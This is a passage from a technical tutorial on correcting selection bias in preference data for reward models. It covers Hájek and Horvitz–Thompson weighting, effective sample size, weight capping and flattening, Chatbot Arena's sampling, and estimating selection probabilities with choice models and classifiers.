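The estimate is nonetheless unbiased. If every elephant weighed 4 tonnes, the herd would weigh 200 tonnes. The estimate would be 4.04 tonnes with 99% probability and 19,600 tonnes with 1% probability, which averages to 200 tonnes. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out that the estimate is far from the truth in every possible sample.

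If the statistician divides by the sum of the weights, the selection probability cancels and the average weight is estimated as (y / π) / (1 / π) = y. Multiplying by 50 gives the owner's original answer. Hájek's reply to Basu, which Datta and Polson recount, went further and brought in a known quantity A_k related to each elephant's weight Y_k, such as its weight three years ago:

estimated total = (Σ A_k over the herd) × (Σ Y_k / π_k) / (Σ A_k / π_k)

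The last two sums cover only the elephants in the sample. If the draw picked Jumbo and he had grown by 5%, the estimate would be 5% more than the herd's old total. Setting every A_k to 1 gives ordinary Hájek weighting.

The cancellation can also bias the estimate. If the plan had given Jumbo the 99% chance, the ordinary Hájek estimate would nearly always have been 50 times Jumbo's weight. The bias is of order 1/n, which is small when n is 1,400 but can be large when n is 1, as it is here.

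### Three conditions

Both methods rely on ignorable selection, overlap and correct selection probabilities.

Suppose ignorability fails because annotators are more likely to label a short pair when they prefer the more detailed answer. If they prefer the more detailed answer in 320 of the 400 labelled short pairs, instead of 280, the weights are still 20 and 2, but the weighted share is 72%. The developer can't detect the problem from the number of labelled pairs of each length, because those numbers haven't changed.

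If short pairs never get labels, overlap fails because there are no labelled short pairs to upweight. The weighted loss then covers only long pairs, and the one-parameter model learns their 40%. A tiny but nonzero labelling probability satisfies overlap, but it produces huge weights and therefore high variance.

Errors in the probabilities change how much each pair counts. If the developer uses an estimate π̂ in place of π, a pair counts on average π / π̂ times instead of once. Recording the 5% for short pairs as 10% halves their weight, and the weighted share becomes

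(280 × 10 + 400 × 2) / (400 × 10 + 1,000 × 2) = 60%

Only relative errors in the probabilities affect the Hájek share. If the developer mistakenly halves both probabilities, the Hájek share stays at 64%, but the Horvitz–Thompson share doubles to 128%.

In an experiment on a different task, a Hájek estimate left most of the selection bias in place. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines what happens when evaluators test whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful using only the problems that the model solved. The faithfulness score on all problems was 50.7%. Weighting the solved problems by the inverse of their estimated chance of being solved, given the number of steps, produced 56.4% and removed only 23% of the gap due to selection. A more flexible estimate, with a separate probability for each group of problems, removed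 34%. Since most of the gap remained, solved and unsolved problems probably differed in ways that the recorded features did not capture.

The formulas also assume that the developer can tell an unlabelled output from a disliked one. If the only feedback is whether users copy an answer, they may leave it uncopied because they disliked it or because they had no reason to copy it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore jointly estimates the preference and the propensity to act.

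### A causal version of the conditions

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) arrives at similar conditions by treating preference learning as a causal inference problem. The treatment is a prompt and two completions shown to a person, and the outcome is the person's label. Each person has a potential outcome for every possible pair, which is the choice they would make if they saw it. The data contain only their choices on the pairs they saw.

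They start from three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the choice the person would make on that pair.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the pair a person sees does not depend on what they would choose.
- **Positivity:** every combination of a prompt and two completions has some chance of appearing.

Unconfoundedness resembles ignorable selection, but it concerns who judges which texts, whereas ignorability concerns which pairs get a label. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such detail more than other users do. If every one of these conversations gets a label, all selection probabilities are 1, so the three conditions for weighting hold and the weights change nothing. The data could still mislead a developer about how lay users would judge the same answers. To find out, the developer would have to show the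 answers to lay users too, or at least record expertise and have some overlap in the texts the two groups judge.

Positivity can't realistically hold for whole texts, since most possible texts never appear in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead make the weaker assumption that a limited set of underlying features determines the reward and that every combination of those features can occur. This assumption is similar to overlap in weighting, which also concerns kinds of pairs rather than individual texts.

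They tested what happens when some combinations are rare. Using UltraFeedback, they built training sets in which the correlation between the truthfulness and instruction-following scores ranged from 0 to 0.9, and generated the preferences from a fixed formula. As the correlation rose, accuracy on new pairs like the training ones fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two scores were negatively correlated, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the problem is not confined to artificial data.

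Kobalczyk and van der Schaar rely on the reward model to predict the missing choices instead of weighting, so they do not assume correct selection probabilities. In a second experiment, on HH-RLHF, some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and they varied how often the type of prompt matched the rater's objective. When it always matched, all three reward models scored below 55% on mismatched cases. If it matched 90% of the time, a developer who had recorded the prompt type could restore an even mix with weights of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for matched cases and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for mismatched ones. At 100%, there would be no mismatched cases to weight. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead changed the architecture, giving each objective its own output and training the shared layers to hide which objective a rater had. This improved accuracy on mismatched cases when the training data contained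 some of them.

### Why both losses train the same model

Let W = Σ S_i / π_i be the sum of the weights. For a given set of labels, the two losses are related by

L_H(θ) = (N / W) × L_HT(θ)

W depends on which pairs have labels and on their selection probabilities, but not on θ. Dividing by W instead of N therefore rescales the loss by a constant and doesn't change which θ minimizes it.

For the one-parameter model, the minimum of either loss satisfies

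σ(θ) = (Σ S_i Y_i / π_i) / (Σ S_i / π_i)

with Y_i = 1 if people prefer the more detailed answer. The right-hand side is the Hájek share. In the case with 420 short pairs, a developer who minimises the Horvitz–Thompson loss thus gets 64.2%, not 66.8%. Hájek's lower variance is an advantage for estimating averages, but training on the full dataset yields the same reward model either way.

The constant matters when the developer wants to know the loss itself. With 420 labelled short pairs in a held-out set, the Horvitz–Thompson loss is W / N = 1.04 times the Hájek loss. Both losses would rank two reward models the same way on that set, but comparing a loss with a fixed threshold, or with a result from another set, could lead to the wrong conclusion. The test pairs must also be separate from the training pairs, because the proof of unbiasedness assumes a fixed θ, and training chooses θ to make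 the loss on its own labels low.

The scale of the loss also matters for regularisation. Developers often add a penalty for large parameters, and making the loss larger reduces the penalty's relative influence. If they use the raw weights 20 and 2 but divide by the 1,400 labelled pairs instead of the 10,000 in the pool, the loss is 7.1 times too large and the penalty has only about a seventh of its intended influence.

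### Small batches can cancel the weights

Developers train large reward models with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each small random batch of labelled pairs. Applying the Hájek formula within each batch makes the denominator change from batch to batch, so the equivalence no longer holds.

With a batch of one pair, the loss is w × ℓ / w = ℓ, so the weight cancels and training is unweighted. With two pairs, the weights have an effect only if the batch contains both a short pair and a long one. A batch of two long pairs still has the same total influence as a batch of two short ones, although it represents a tenth as many pairs in the pool.

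The table shows what the one-parameter model learns from the 1,400 labelled pairs if each batch is a random draw and the learning rate is very small.

| Pairs per batch | Share preferring detail | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | −0.057 |
| 2 | 53.6% | +0.143 |
| 4 | 58.6% | +0.346 |
| 8 | 61.7% | +0.479 |
| 32 | 63.6% | +0.557 |
| Whole dataset | 64.0% | +0.575 |

This is the same ratio bias, but it is now of order 1 over the batch size and enters every update, so training for longer does not average it away. Small batches shrink the largest weights, much as deliberate clipping would, but the amount of shrinkage depends on a batch size the developer probably chose for other reasons. If some kinds of pairs were rarer than in this example and had larger weights, a batch of 32 pairs could be far too small.

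Some standard software works this way. The documentation for PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*, a loss function in a popular machine-learning library, shows that the default "mean" setting divides by the sum of the weights in the batch if each target is a single class. If the targets are probabilities, the same setting divides by the number of examples. A user who posted *Weird Behavior in CrossEntropyLoss* on the library's forum had noticed that the weights made no difference with a batch of one, and asked if this was a bug. (The weights in this function belong to classes and not to individual examples, but they cancel in the same way.)

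A large total batch does not help if the software normalises on each processor before averaging. If 32 processors each handle one pair, divide its weighted loss by its weight, and then average the results, the weights cancel and the training is again unweighted.

### How to keep the weights

One solution is to normalise the weights once, over the whole labelled dataset. The developer divides each weight by the average weight of the labelled pairs, which gives 2.8 for short pairs and 0.28 for long ones. In each batch, the software multiplies each pair's loss by its fixed weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of pairs in the batch. The average gradient over random batches then equals the gradient of the full Hájek loss, whatever the batch size.

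The developer can also draw pairs in proportion to their weights and train on them with the unweighted loss, which works even with a batch size of one. In the example, each labelled short pair would be ten times as likely to be drawn as each labelled long pair, so batches would average 80% short pairs, as in the pool.

*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that reweighting and resampling give the same average gradient, but its variance can differ greatly. By the paper's formulas, if short and long pairs have gradients of similar size, the average squared gradient from a single draw is 2.3 times as large with fixed weights as with resampling. Fixed weights cause an occasional large step when a rare pair with a large weight is drawn, while resampling draws that pair more often and takes steps of ordinary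 size.

Such jumps can change where training ends up. An and colleagues constructed a loss with two minima, in which the group that produces the better minimum makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample. Their stability conditions allow a learning rate of up to 2 with resampling, but only up to 1/3 with reweighting. In a run with a learning rate of 0.5, reweighted training started close to the better minimum and moved to the worse one, while resampled training stayed near the better one. This loss is deliberately simple, with one parameter, but resampling also did better in their experiments on classification, regression and reinforcement learning.

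Resampling adds no information. A run of 1,400 draws would include about 1,120 short pairs, so each of the 400 labelled ones would appear 2.8 times on average. A developer who resamples must remove the weights from the loss. Using both resampling and weights would make a short pair count 100 times as much as a long one instead of 10 times, and the one-parameter model would learn a share of 69.3%, close to the 70% for short pairs alone.

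## How much variance do the weights add, and when is that worth paying?

Weighting is worthwhile when the squared bias it removes exceeds the variance it adds. It adds variance because the result depends mostly on fewer labels. In the running example, the 400 labelled short pairs carry 80% of the total weight, so most of the variance in the weighted result comes from chance variation in those 400 judgements, and the 1,000 labels on long pairs do little to reduce it.

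### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives a short derivation. Suppose the outcomes Y_i of the n labels are independent and have the same variance σ², and the weights w_i are fixed numbers. The weighted average then has the variance

Var(Σ w_i Y_i / Σ w_i) = σ² Σw_i² / (Σw_i)²

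An equally weighted average of m labels has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m is

n_eff = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i²

In the running example, Σw is 400 × 20 + 1,000 × 2 = 10,000, and Σw² is 400 × 20² + 1,000 × 2² = 164,000. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 164,000 ≈ 610, less than half of the 1,400 labels. Short pairs contribute 160,000 of Σw². If the developer had labelled 500 long pairs instead of 1,000 and given each a weight of 4, the effective sample size would have fallen only to about 595.

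### When the formula misleads

The derivation assumes that every label has the same variance, whatever its weight. This is nearly true in the running example, where the variance of one vote, p(1 − p), is 0.21 for short pairs and 0.24 for long ones. With these actual variances, the 1,400 labels give an estimate as precise as 625 labels would if they were split between short and long pairs in the pool's proportions, which is close to the formula's 610.

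It is far from true in the previous section's pool of 2,000 ties and 8,000 pairs with 99% agreement. The weights are still 2 for the ties and 20 for the clear-cut pairs, so the formula still gives 610. But a vote on a tie has a variance of 0.25, against 0.0099 for a vote on a clear-cut pair. For the share of people who prefer the first answer, the variances are

- 400 clear-cut pairs and 1,000 ties, weighted: 0.8² × 0.0099 / 400 + 0.2² × 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.000026
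- 1,120 clear-cut pairs and 280 ties, as in the pool: 0.8² × 0.0099 / 1,120 + 0.2² × 0.25 / 280 = 0.000041

The 1,400 selected labels are therefore as informative as about 2,240 labels spread in the pool's proportions. Uneven selection with weights lowered the variance because it put most of the labels on the pairs whose votes are hardest to predict, which also have the highest expected loss. The same happens to the gradients in training. For an accurate reward model, the variance of the gradient from one vote is proportional to p(1 − p), so near-ties contribute the most noise and extra labels help most there.

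Owen's lectures include a more extreme case, estimating the chance that a software project with an expected duration of about 18 days takes more than 70. Hardly any ordinary simulation runs that long, so Owen simulates longer task times and weights the results to correct for the change. In a first attempt with 10,000 simulations, the effective sample size was 4.9, and one simulation had 43% of the weight. A better design had an effective sample size of about 7,470 out of 200,000. That is a 96% loss by the formula, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than without importance sampling.

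Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 technical report by Kong and list the approximations behind it. The formula approximates n times the variance of an estimate from a random sample, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. The true value can exceed n, as it did with the ties, and it falls to zero if the weighted estimate has infinite variance. The formula, however, always gives a number between 1 and n, and it depends only on the weights. If a developer resamples 1,400 pairs in proportion to their weights and then applies the formula to the new dataset, in which every weight is 1, it gives 1,400, although resampling has added no information.

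Elvira and colleagues suggest replacing each w_i with w_i|h_i|, where h_i is the quantity to be averaged, such as the loss. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes the same version for recommender systems, with the reward in place of h. This version works less well for votes. In the running example, it gives 361 if a vote for the more detailed answer is coded as 1, and 257 if a vote for the other answer is. Neither number measures the precision of the share, so calculating the variance directly is safer.

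### Comparing bias with variance

Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so it can be used to compare the bias that weighting removes with the variance it adds. For the original preferences of 70% and 40%, the unweighted share is off by 15.4 percentage points, so its squared bias is 0.0238. The weights raise the variance from 0.00017 to 0.00035, a trivial increase by comparison.

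Now suppose people prefer the more detailed answer in 68% of long pairs instead of 40%. The share over the pool is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 68% = 69.6%, and the share among the labelled pairs is (280 + 680) / 1,400 = 68.6%. The bias is only 1 point. With p(1 − p) equal to 0.21 for short pairs and 0.2176 for long ones, the errors are

- unweighted: 0.0103² + (400 × 0.21 + 1,000 × 0.2176) / 1,400² = 0.00011 + 0.00015 = 0.00026
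- weighted: (400 × 20² × 0.21 + 1,000 × 2² × 0.2176) / 10,000² = 0.00034

Here the developer does better without weights. But if the pool is ten times as large and the selection probabilities stay the same, both variances fall to a tenth while the bias remains.

| Preference, short / long pairs | Labels | Squared error, unweighted | Squared error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 40% | 1,400 | 0.02397 | 0.00035 |
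| 70% / 68% | 1,400 | 0.00026 | 0.00034 |
| 70% / 68% | 14,000 | 0.00012 | 0.00003 |

When votes on all kinds of pairs have a similar variance σ², weighting gives the smaller error if

bias² > σ² × (1/n_eff − 1/n)

With 1,400 labels, the break-even bias is about 1.4 points, which corresponds to a 2.7-point difference between the preferences for short and long pairs. In the 68% case, weighting becomes the better choice at about 2,500 labels. As the dataset grows, any fixed bias will eventually outweigh the extra variance, so the case for weighting is stronger with more labels.

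A developer can estimate the bias from the difference between the weighted and unweighted results. In both versions of the example, this difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of 1 point but not one of 15. A difference no larger than its standard error is therefore weak evidence for using weights, though there could still be a bias of a point or two.

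The comparison also depends on the reward model. If the model has separate parameters for short and long pairs, each parameter is fitted only to pairs of equal weight, so the weights cancel and add no variance. They add variance when pairs with different weights share a parameter. If the model is also correctly specified, there is no bias to remove, so weighting only discards information.

How much they discard depends on which pairs are informative. Suppose a correct model has one shared parameter, and a label on a long pair carries ten times as much information about it as a label on a short pair. Counting a short label as one unit, the unweighted fit uses 400 + 10,000 = 10,400 units. The weighted fit is only as precise as one based on

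(8,000 × 1 + 2,000 × 10)² / (400 × 20² × 1 + 1,000 × 2² × 10) = 3,920 units

Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, analyse this effect for developers who choose which examples to label. They attribute it to the curvature of the average loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Higher curvature makes the parameter estimates more precise. Selecting informative examples raises the curvature, but inverse-propensity weights return it to its value in the full pool. Kolossov and colleagues prove that weighted selection is suboptimal under a broad set of conditions, and that its disadvantage can be arbitrarily large.

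They also trained logistic regression on 2,048 features of up to 34,345 images, using a separately trained model to decide which images to label. When they compared the best weighted and unweighted schemes at each subset size, the unweighted one often had the lower test error. Some subsets gave a lower test error than the full dataset. The test images came from the original population, so these errors include any bias from leaving out the weights. These results favour unweighted training when the selection rule seeks out informative pairs and the model fits well, but they don't help a developer whose one-parameter model is off by 15 points.

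### Capping, flattening and relative weights

A developer can also use a compromise between full weights and none. Each of the following methods shrinks the largest weights relative to the smallest, which lowers the variance but brings back some of the bias.

Capping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. With a cap of 10, each short pair has a weight of 10 and each long pair a weight of 2, so the weighted share is (280 × 10 + 400 × 2) / 6,000 = 60%. The effective size rises to 6,000² / 44,000 = 818. The divisor for the share must be the sum of the capped weights, because dividing by the pool size of 10,000 would give 36%.

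Flattening raises each weight to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weights). With λ = 0.5, the weights are √20 ≈ 4.47 and √2 ≈ 1.41, so short pairs count 3.2 times as much as long ones instead of 10 times. The share is then 56.8%, and the effective size is about 1,026.

Relative weights compare the pool with a mixture of the pool and the labelled data. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, define them as

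r_α(x) = f(x) / (α f(x) + (1 − α) g(x))

Here f(x) is the share of the pool with features x, g(x) is the share of the labelled pairs with those features, and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is the ordinary weight f/g. For any larger α, the denominator is at least αf(x), so no weight exceeds 1/α, even for pairs that almost never get labels. In the example, short pairs have f = 0.8 and g = 0.286, so with α = 0.5 their weight is 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.143) = 1.47. The weight for long pairs is 0.44, and the share is 57.2%.

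The table shows the squared error of each method for the original preferences and for the variant with 68%, using 1,400 labels.

| Weights | Share (original) | Effective size | Squared error (original) | Squared error (68% variant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 1,400 | 0.02397 | 0.00026 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 56.8% | 1,026 | 0.00546 | 0.00023 |
| Relative, α = 0.5 | 57.2% | 995 | 0.00481 | 0.00023 |
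| Capped at 10 | 60.0% | 818 | 0.00186 | 0.00026 |
| Relative, α = 0.1 | 62.8% | 668 | 0.00047 | 0.00032 |
| Full | 64.0% | 610 | 0.00035 | 0.00034 |

In the original example, every compromise does worse than full weights, because even a small remaining part of the 15-point bias outweighs the reduction in variance. In the variant, flattening and relative weights with α = 0.5 both do better than either full weights or no weights. A larger effective sample size does not by itself mean a better estimate, since the unweighted fit always has the largest.

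Kimura and Hino describe full weights as numerically unstable in small samples. They consider relative weights more stable to compute than flattened ones, because flattening still requires the ordinary ratio f/g, which can be enormous. Ackermann and colleagues, who weight pairs to follow a changing policy, combine both methods. They flatten with λ = 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014, and use a mixture of 90% original data and 10% data from the new policy. Flattening this strongly leaves little of the original correction, though their win rates showed no clear trend across five settings. Their ratios are multiplied over all the words in two answers, so they can be far more extreme than the 20 and 2 in the example.

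Capping can also make a model worse. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, tried it on a simulated classification task with known weights. It had no effect until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, which made the classifier worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation error. They got better results by sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into groups and giving each example its group's average weight. This ranges from no weighting, with a single group, to full weighting, with one example per group. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, the error fell faster than with full weights as the training set grew.

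Changing which pairs get labels can limit the weights without bringing back bias. Owen describes defensive mixtures, in which a fixed fraction of the sample comes from the target distribution. If the developer drew 140 of the 1,400 labelled pairs at random from the pool and the rest in the old proportions, the sample would contain about 472 short pairs and 928 long ones. Full weights would give it an effective size of 715, compared with 610 before. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weights with predicted labels, can also reduce the variance if the predictions are good.

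### Guarantees for weighted losses

Statistical learning theory bounds how far the loss measured on a sample can be from the true loss over the pool. Cortes and colleagues prove such bounds for weighted losses. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and scale the weights to average 1 over the labelled distribution. Let M be the largest weight and d the average squared weight. For one fixed model and n labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

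true loss ≤ weighted loss + 2M ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2d ln(1/δ) / n)

When n is large, the last term usually dominates, and it depends on the effective sample size, n/d. In the running example, the scaled weights are 2.8 and 0.28, so d is 2.3 and n/d is 610. With 95% probability, the true loss exceeds the weighted loss by at most 0.10. With 1,400 random labels and equal weights, that margin would be 0.07.

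Training picks the best of many models, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once. For a finite set of models, this adds the natural log of the number of models to ln(1/δ). With a million models, the margin in the example grows from 0.10 to 0.26.

A simpler bound uses only the largest weight and can be far too loose. Suppose 0.1% of the pool has a weight of 1,000 and the remaining pairs have weights close to 1. With 100,000 labels, the simpler bound gives a margin of 4.3, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. The average squared weight is about 2, and the bound above gives a margin of 0.03. The heavily weighted pairs are so rare that even a total failure on them would add only 0.001 to the pool loss.

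*Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves of equal width whose centres are 0.05 standard deviations apart. The curves are almost identical, but the ratio between them, which is the weight, grows without limit in the tails. The huge weights occur only where both curves are close to zero, so the average squared weight is finite, at 1.0025.

Cortes and colleagues show that learning is still possible when the weights have no upper limit, provided the average squared weight, d, is finite. Their simplified guarantee improves more slowly in this case, and halving its margin takes about 6.3 times as many labels instead of 4. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the weighted loss has a fixed positive probability of being off by √((d − 1) / (4n)) or more for at least one model in the set, where n is the number of labels. A sharper proof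 therefore cannot remove the dependence on the squared weights.

Their simulations show how badly weighting can fail when the squared weights are too large. In one task, the training clusters were narrower than those in the target population. Weighted training learned quickly when the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide, but when they were 0.3 times as wide, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. For normal distributions, the average squared weight is finite only if the training width is more than about 0.71 times the target width. Below that, a few extreme examples get most of the weight and can determine which model is selected.

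Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound for weighted reward models. It requires bounded rewards, because the logistic loss otherwise has no upper limit, and its margin grows in proportion to the largest weight. Owen cites another rule, by Chatterjee and Diaconis, that the necessary sample size is roughly e^K, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution to the sampled one. In the running example K is 0.57 and e^K is only 1.8, so the rule is easily satisfied. At a divergence of 20, it would require about 485 million labels.

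Cortes and colleagues assume throughout that the weights are known exactly. If the developer has to estimate them, the estimation errors add to these margins.

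## Where do the selection probabilities come from, and what if they are wrong?

The most reliable selection probabilities are the ones a sampling program logs as it draws the pairs. If people chose which pairs to label, the developer has to estimate the probabilities, using either a model of how people pick from a list or a classifier that separates labelled pairs from unlabelled ones. Errors in the estimates can leave some of the selection bias in place or overcorrect it. Even so, good estimates often give more precise results than the true probabilities.

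### Probabilities logged by the sampler

A program that draws pairs at random has to compute each pair's chance before the draw, so logging it costs almost nothing. Chatbot Arena is a well-documented case. Chiang and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model that scores whole chatbots instead of single completions. They weight each vote by the inverse of the chance of drawing that pairing of chatbots:

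scores = the values ξ that minimise Σ ℓ_t(ξ) / P(A_t)

Here A_t is the pairing in battle t, P(A_t) is the chance of drawing it, and ℓ_t is the logistic loss on the vote. A vote on a pairing with a 2% chance gets a weight of 50, and a vote on a pairing with a 0.2% chance gets 500. The weighted sum approximates the loss on a dataset in which every pairing is equally common. A developer who trains a reward model on the same votes may want a different mix, such as more battles between strong chatbots. Each vote's weight is then its pairing's share of that mix divided by P(A_t).

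The paper's sampling rule sets the probabilities as follows:

P_t(a) ∝ √(V_a / n_a) − √(V_a / (n_a + 1))

where n_a is the number of votes on pairing a so far and V_a is an estimated variance. If two pairings have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as one with 400. The probabilities change as votes arrive, so the log has to contain the one in force at each draw. Chiang and colleagues also require every probability to stay above some fixed positive number, which is the overlap condition again.

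The site's sampling has been more uneven than this rule suggests. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from January to March 2025 and calculated each model's share of a day's battles. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with up to 22% for one from xAI and 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. They also found that the site had cut the sampling of 205 of 243 public models to nearly zero, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Some of the researchers had submitted their own models to the leaderboard. Arena, the company that now runs the site, disputed several of the paper's other claims. On sampling, it replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users.

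The sampler draws the models before anyone votes, and the dataset records which models it drew, so the selection is not quality-driven even if strong models are shown more often. Weights can therefore correct the imbalance between pairings as long as every pairing has some chance of being drawn.

Inverse-propensity weights can't correct for battles that stopped happening. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with mostly the first kind in the first 1,000 battles and mostly the second kind in the next 1,000. Retiring model D halfway through changed the final ranking. Model B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind of task but only 20% on the second, so B's win rate against D would be 55% on an even mix. If D leaves before the second kind becomes common, nearly all of its battles with B are on the first kind. Weighting those battles by how rare the pairing is increases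 their total influence but leaves B's win rate against D close to 90%.

Removals can also leave two groups of models with no battles between them, or only battles that the same group always won. Singh and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry scores then have no unique finite solution. Giving the recorded votes positive weights does not change this.

### Weighting by observed frequency

In July 2025 the company, then called LMArena, changed its weights. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear in the data, and adds that the weights widened the confidence intervals and would produce more ties in the rankings. Because this scheme uses estimated frequencies instead of logged probabilities, it can also account for differences in how often people vote. Suppose the site shows two pairings 1,000 times each, and visitors vote in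 600 battles of one and 300 of the other. The logged drawing probabilities are equal, so weights based on them would leave the second pairing with half the influence of the first. Weights based on vote counts would give both pairings the same influence.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page from April 2026, says that sampling is typically uniform, with more battles for new and leading models. It adds that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". The claim is fair for uneven pairings, but the weights do not correct for who votes or what people ask.

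In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena started counting votes from battles it had begun to create from 10% of its ordinary one-model chats. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, with more coding, and weights based only on how models were paired would not restore the old mix of prompts. Arena also found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same organisation as the one used earlier in the chat. It corrected for both biases by adding features to the Bradley–Terry model. Weights would not have been suitable because these biases are in the votes themselves.

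### A choice model for people who pick from a list

If annotators choose which completions to judge, no program has a probability to log. The developer can instead assume that each completion has a "pull", a positive number for how strongly it attracts attention, and that people pick completions in proportion to it:

P(pick completion i) = v_i / Σ v_j

where v_i is the pull of completion i, and the sum runs over every completion still on the list. Pulls usually depend on features such as length and position. Suppose annotators see many lists with one long completion and three short ones, and pick the long one first 40% of the time. If the short ones each have a pull of 1, the long one must have a pull of 2, because 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. This calculation needs the whole list, including the completions that nobody picked.

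A label on a pair requires both completions, so the weight depends on their joint probability. Suppose four completions A, B, C and D have pulls of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and an annotator picks two in turn. The annotator can reach the strongest pair in two ways:

- A and then B: 4/8 × 2/4 = 0.250
- B and then A: 2/8 × 4/6 = 0.167

The chance of comparing A with B is therefore 0.417. For the weakest pair, C and D, it is 2 × (1/8 × 1/7) = 0.036.

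Annotators pick exactly two completions, so choosing C leaves only one place for A, B or D. Because the choices aren't independent, multiplying the probabilities that each completion appears in a comparison gives the wrong probability for the pair. C and D each appear with a probability of 0.310, and multiplying gives 0.096, which is too high by a factor of 2.7.

| Pair | Joint probability | Product of separate probabilities | Share of total weight if the product is used |
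|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.417 | 0.463 | 24.2% |
| A and C (same for A and D) | 0.196 | 0.251 | 21.1% |
| B and C (same for B and D) | 0.077 | 0.177 | 11.8% |
| C and D | 0.036 | 0.096 | 10.0% |

With correct weights, each of the six pairs would have 16.7% of the total weight over many such lists. The products leave much of the original imbalance in place, and comparisons between two unattractive completions still count for too little.

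Even the right joint formula holds only if each completion's pull stays the same whatever else is on the list. If C and D are nearly identical, an annotator who has just picked C may see no point in comparing it with D, and the true probability is then below 0.036. List order can also affect selection, because annotators may not read to the end. Shuffling the list lets the developer separate the effect of position from the effect of the text. The model fails more fundamentally if pull depends on the completion's quality in ways that no recorded feature captures, because selection is then quality-driven.

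### A classifier for labelled and unlabelled pairs

A developer with no log or lists can still train a classifier to predict, from the recorded features, whether a pair has a label. In the running example, 400 of 8,000 short pairs and 1,000 of 2,000 long pairs have labels, so a classifier that uses length would correctly estimate probabilities of 5% and 50%. The classifier should work on pairs, because classifying single completions and multiplying the results would bring back the error in the table above.

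The method requires the features of the unlabelled pairs, or at least of a random sample of them, so developers who keep only what annotators judged cannot use it. Outsiders often cannot either. Arena says that it releases only a fraction of its data. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced one such release, with 140,000 conversations. The ranking example in LMArena's published code loads the two model names and the winner for each battle in that dataset. These fields are enough to count how often each pairing appears among the votes, but not to identify battles that ended without a vote. LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier release by the team behind Chatbot Arena, contains conversations but no preferences. Combining the two datasets would not recreate the original pool, since they may not come from the same set of battles. HelpSteer3 is a partial exception, since the release includes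 its tied pairs.

Many developers balance the two classes when training a classifier, which causes another error. Here, balancing would mean keeping only 1,400 of the 8,600 unlabelled pairs. The classifier would then estimate the probability of a label as 24% for short pairs instead of 5%, and 86% for long ones instead of 50%. These estimates would give weights of 4.1 and 1.2, and a share of 57.5% instead of 64%. Multiplying the estimated odds of a label by the fraction of unlabelled pairs kept, 1,400 / 8,600 = 0.163, restores the correct probabilities.

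High accuracy is a warning sign for this kind of classifier. If labelling were completely random, no feature would help predict it, and the best estimate for every pair would be 14%. One way to measure how well a classifier separates the two groups is the chance that it gives a random labelled pair a higher probability than a random unlabelled one, with ties counting as half. This is 0.5 under random labelling and 0.80 in the running example. A value of 1 would mean that no kind of pair occurs in both groups. Overlap would then fail. (Plain accuracy is less useful here, because a classifier that calls every pair unlabelled is already right 86% of the time.)

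Near-perfect separation can also come from a mistake. The features may include something that exists only for labelled pairs, such as an annotator's ID. Or the classifier may have memorised its training data and so give every labelled pair a probability close to 1. All the weights are then close to 1, and the learned share falls back to 48.6%. To avoid this, developers can split the pool into parts and estimate the probabilities for each part with a classifier trained on the others.

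The useful features for the classifier are those that predict both preferences and labelling. Adding a feature that predicts only labelling can make the estimate noisier. Suppose the day of the week affects labelling but not preferences. Half of the short pairs arrive on busy days and have a 1% chance of being labelled, and the other half have a 9% chance. The correct weights for these pairs are 100 and 11.1. They give the same 64% on average as a weight of 20 for all short pairs, but the effective sample size drops from 610 to 223.

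### How errors in the probabilities change the result

An estimate π̂ multiplies a pair's average influence by r = π / π̂, and the resulting bias in the Hájek share is approximately

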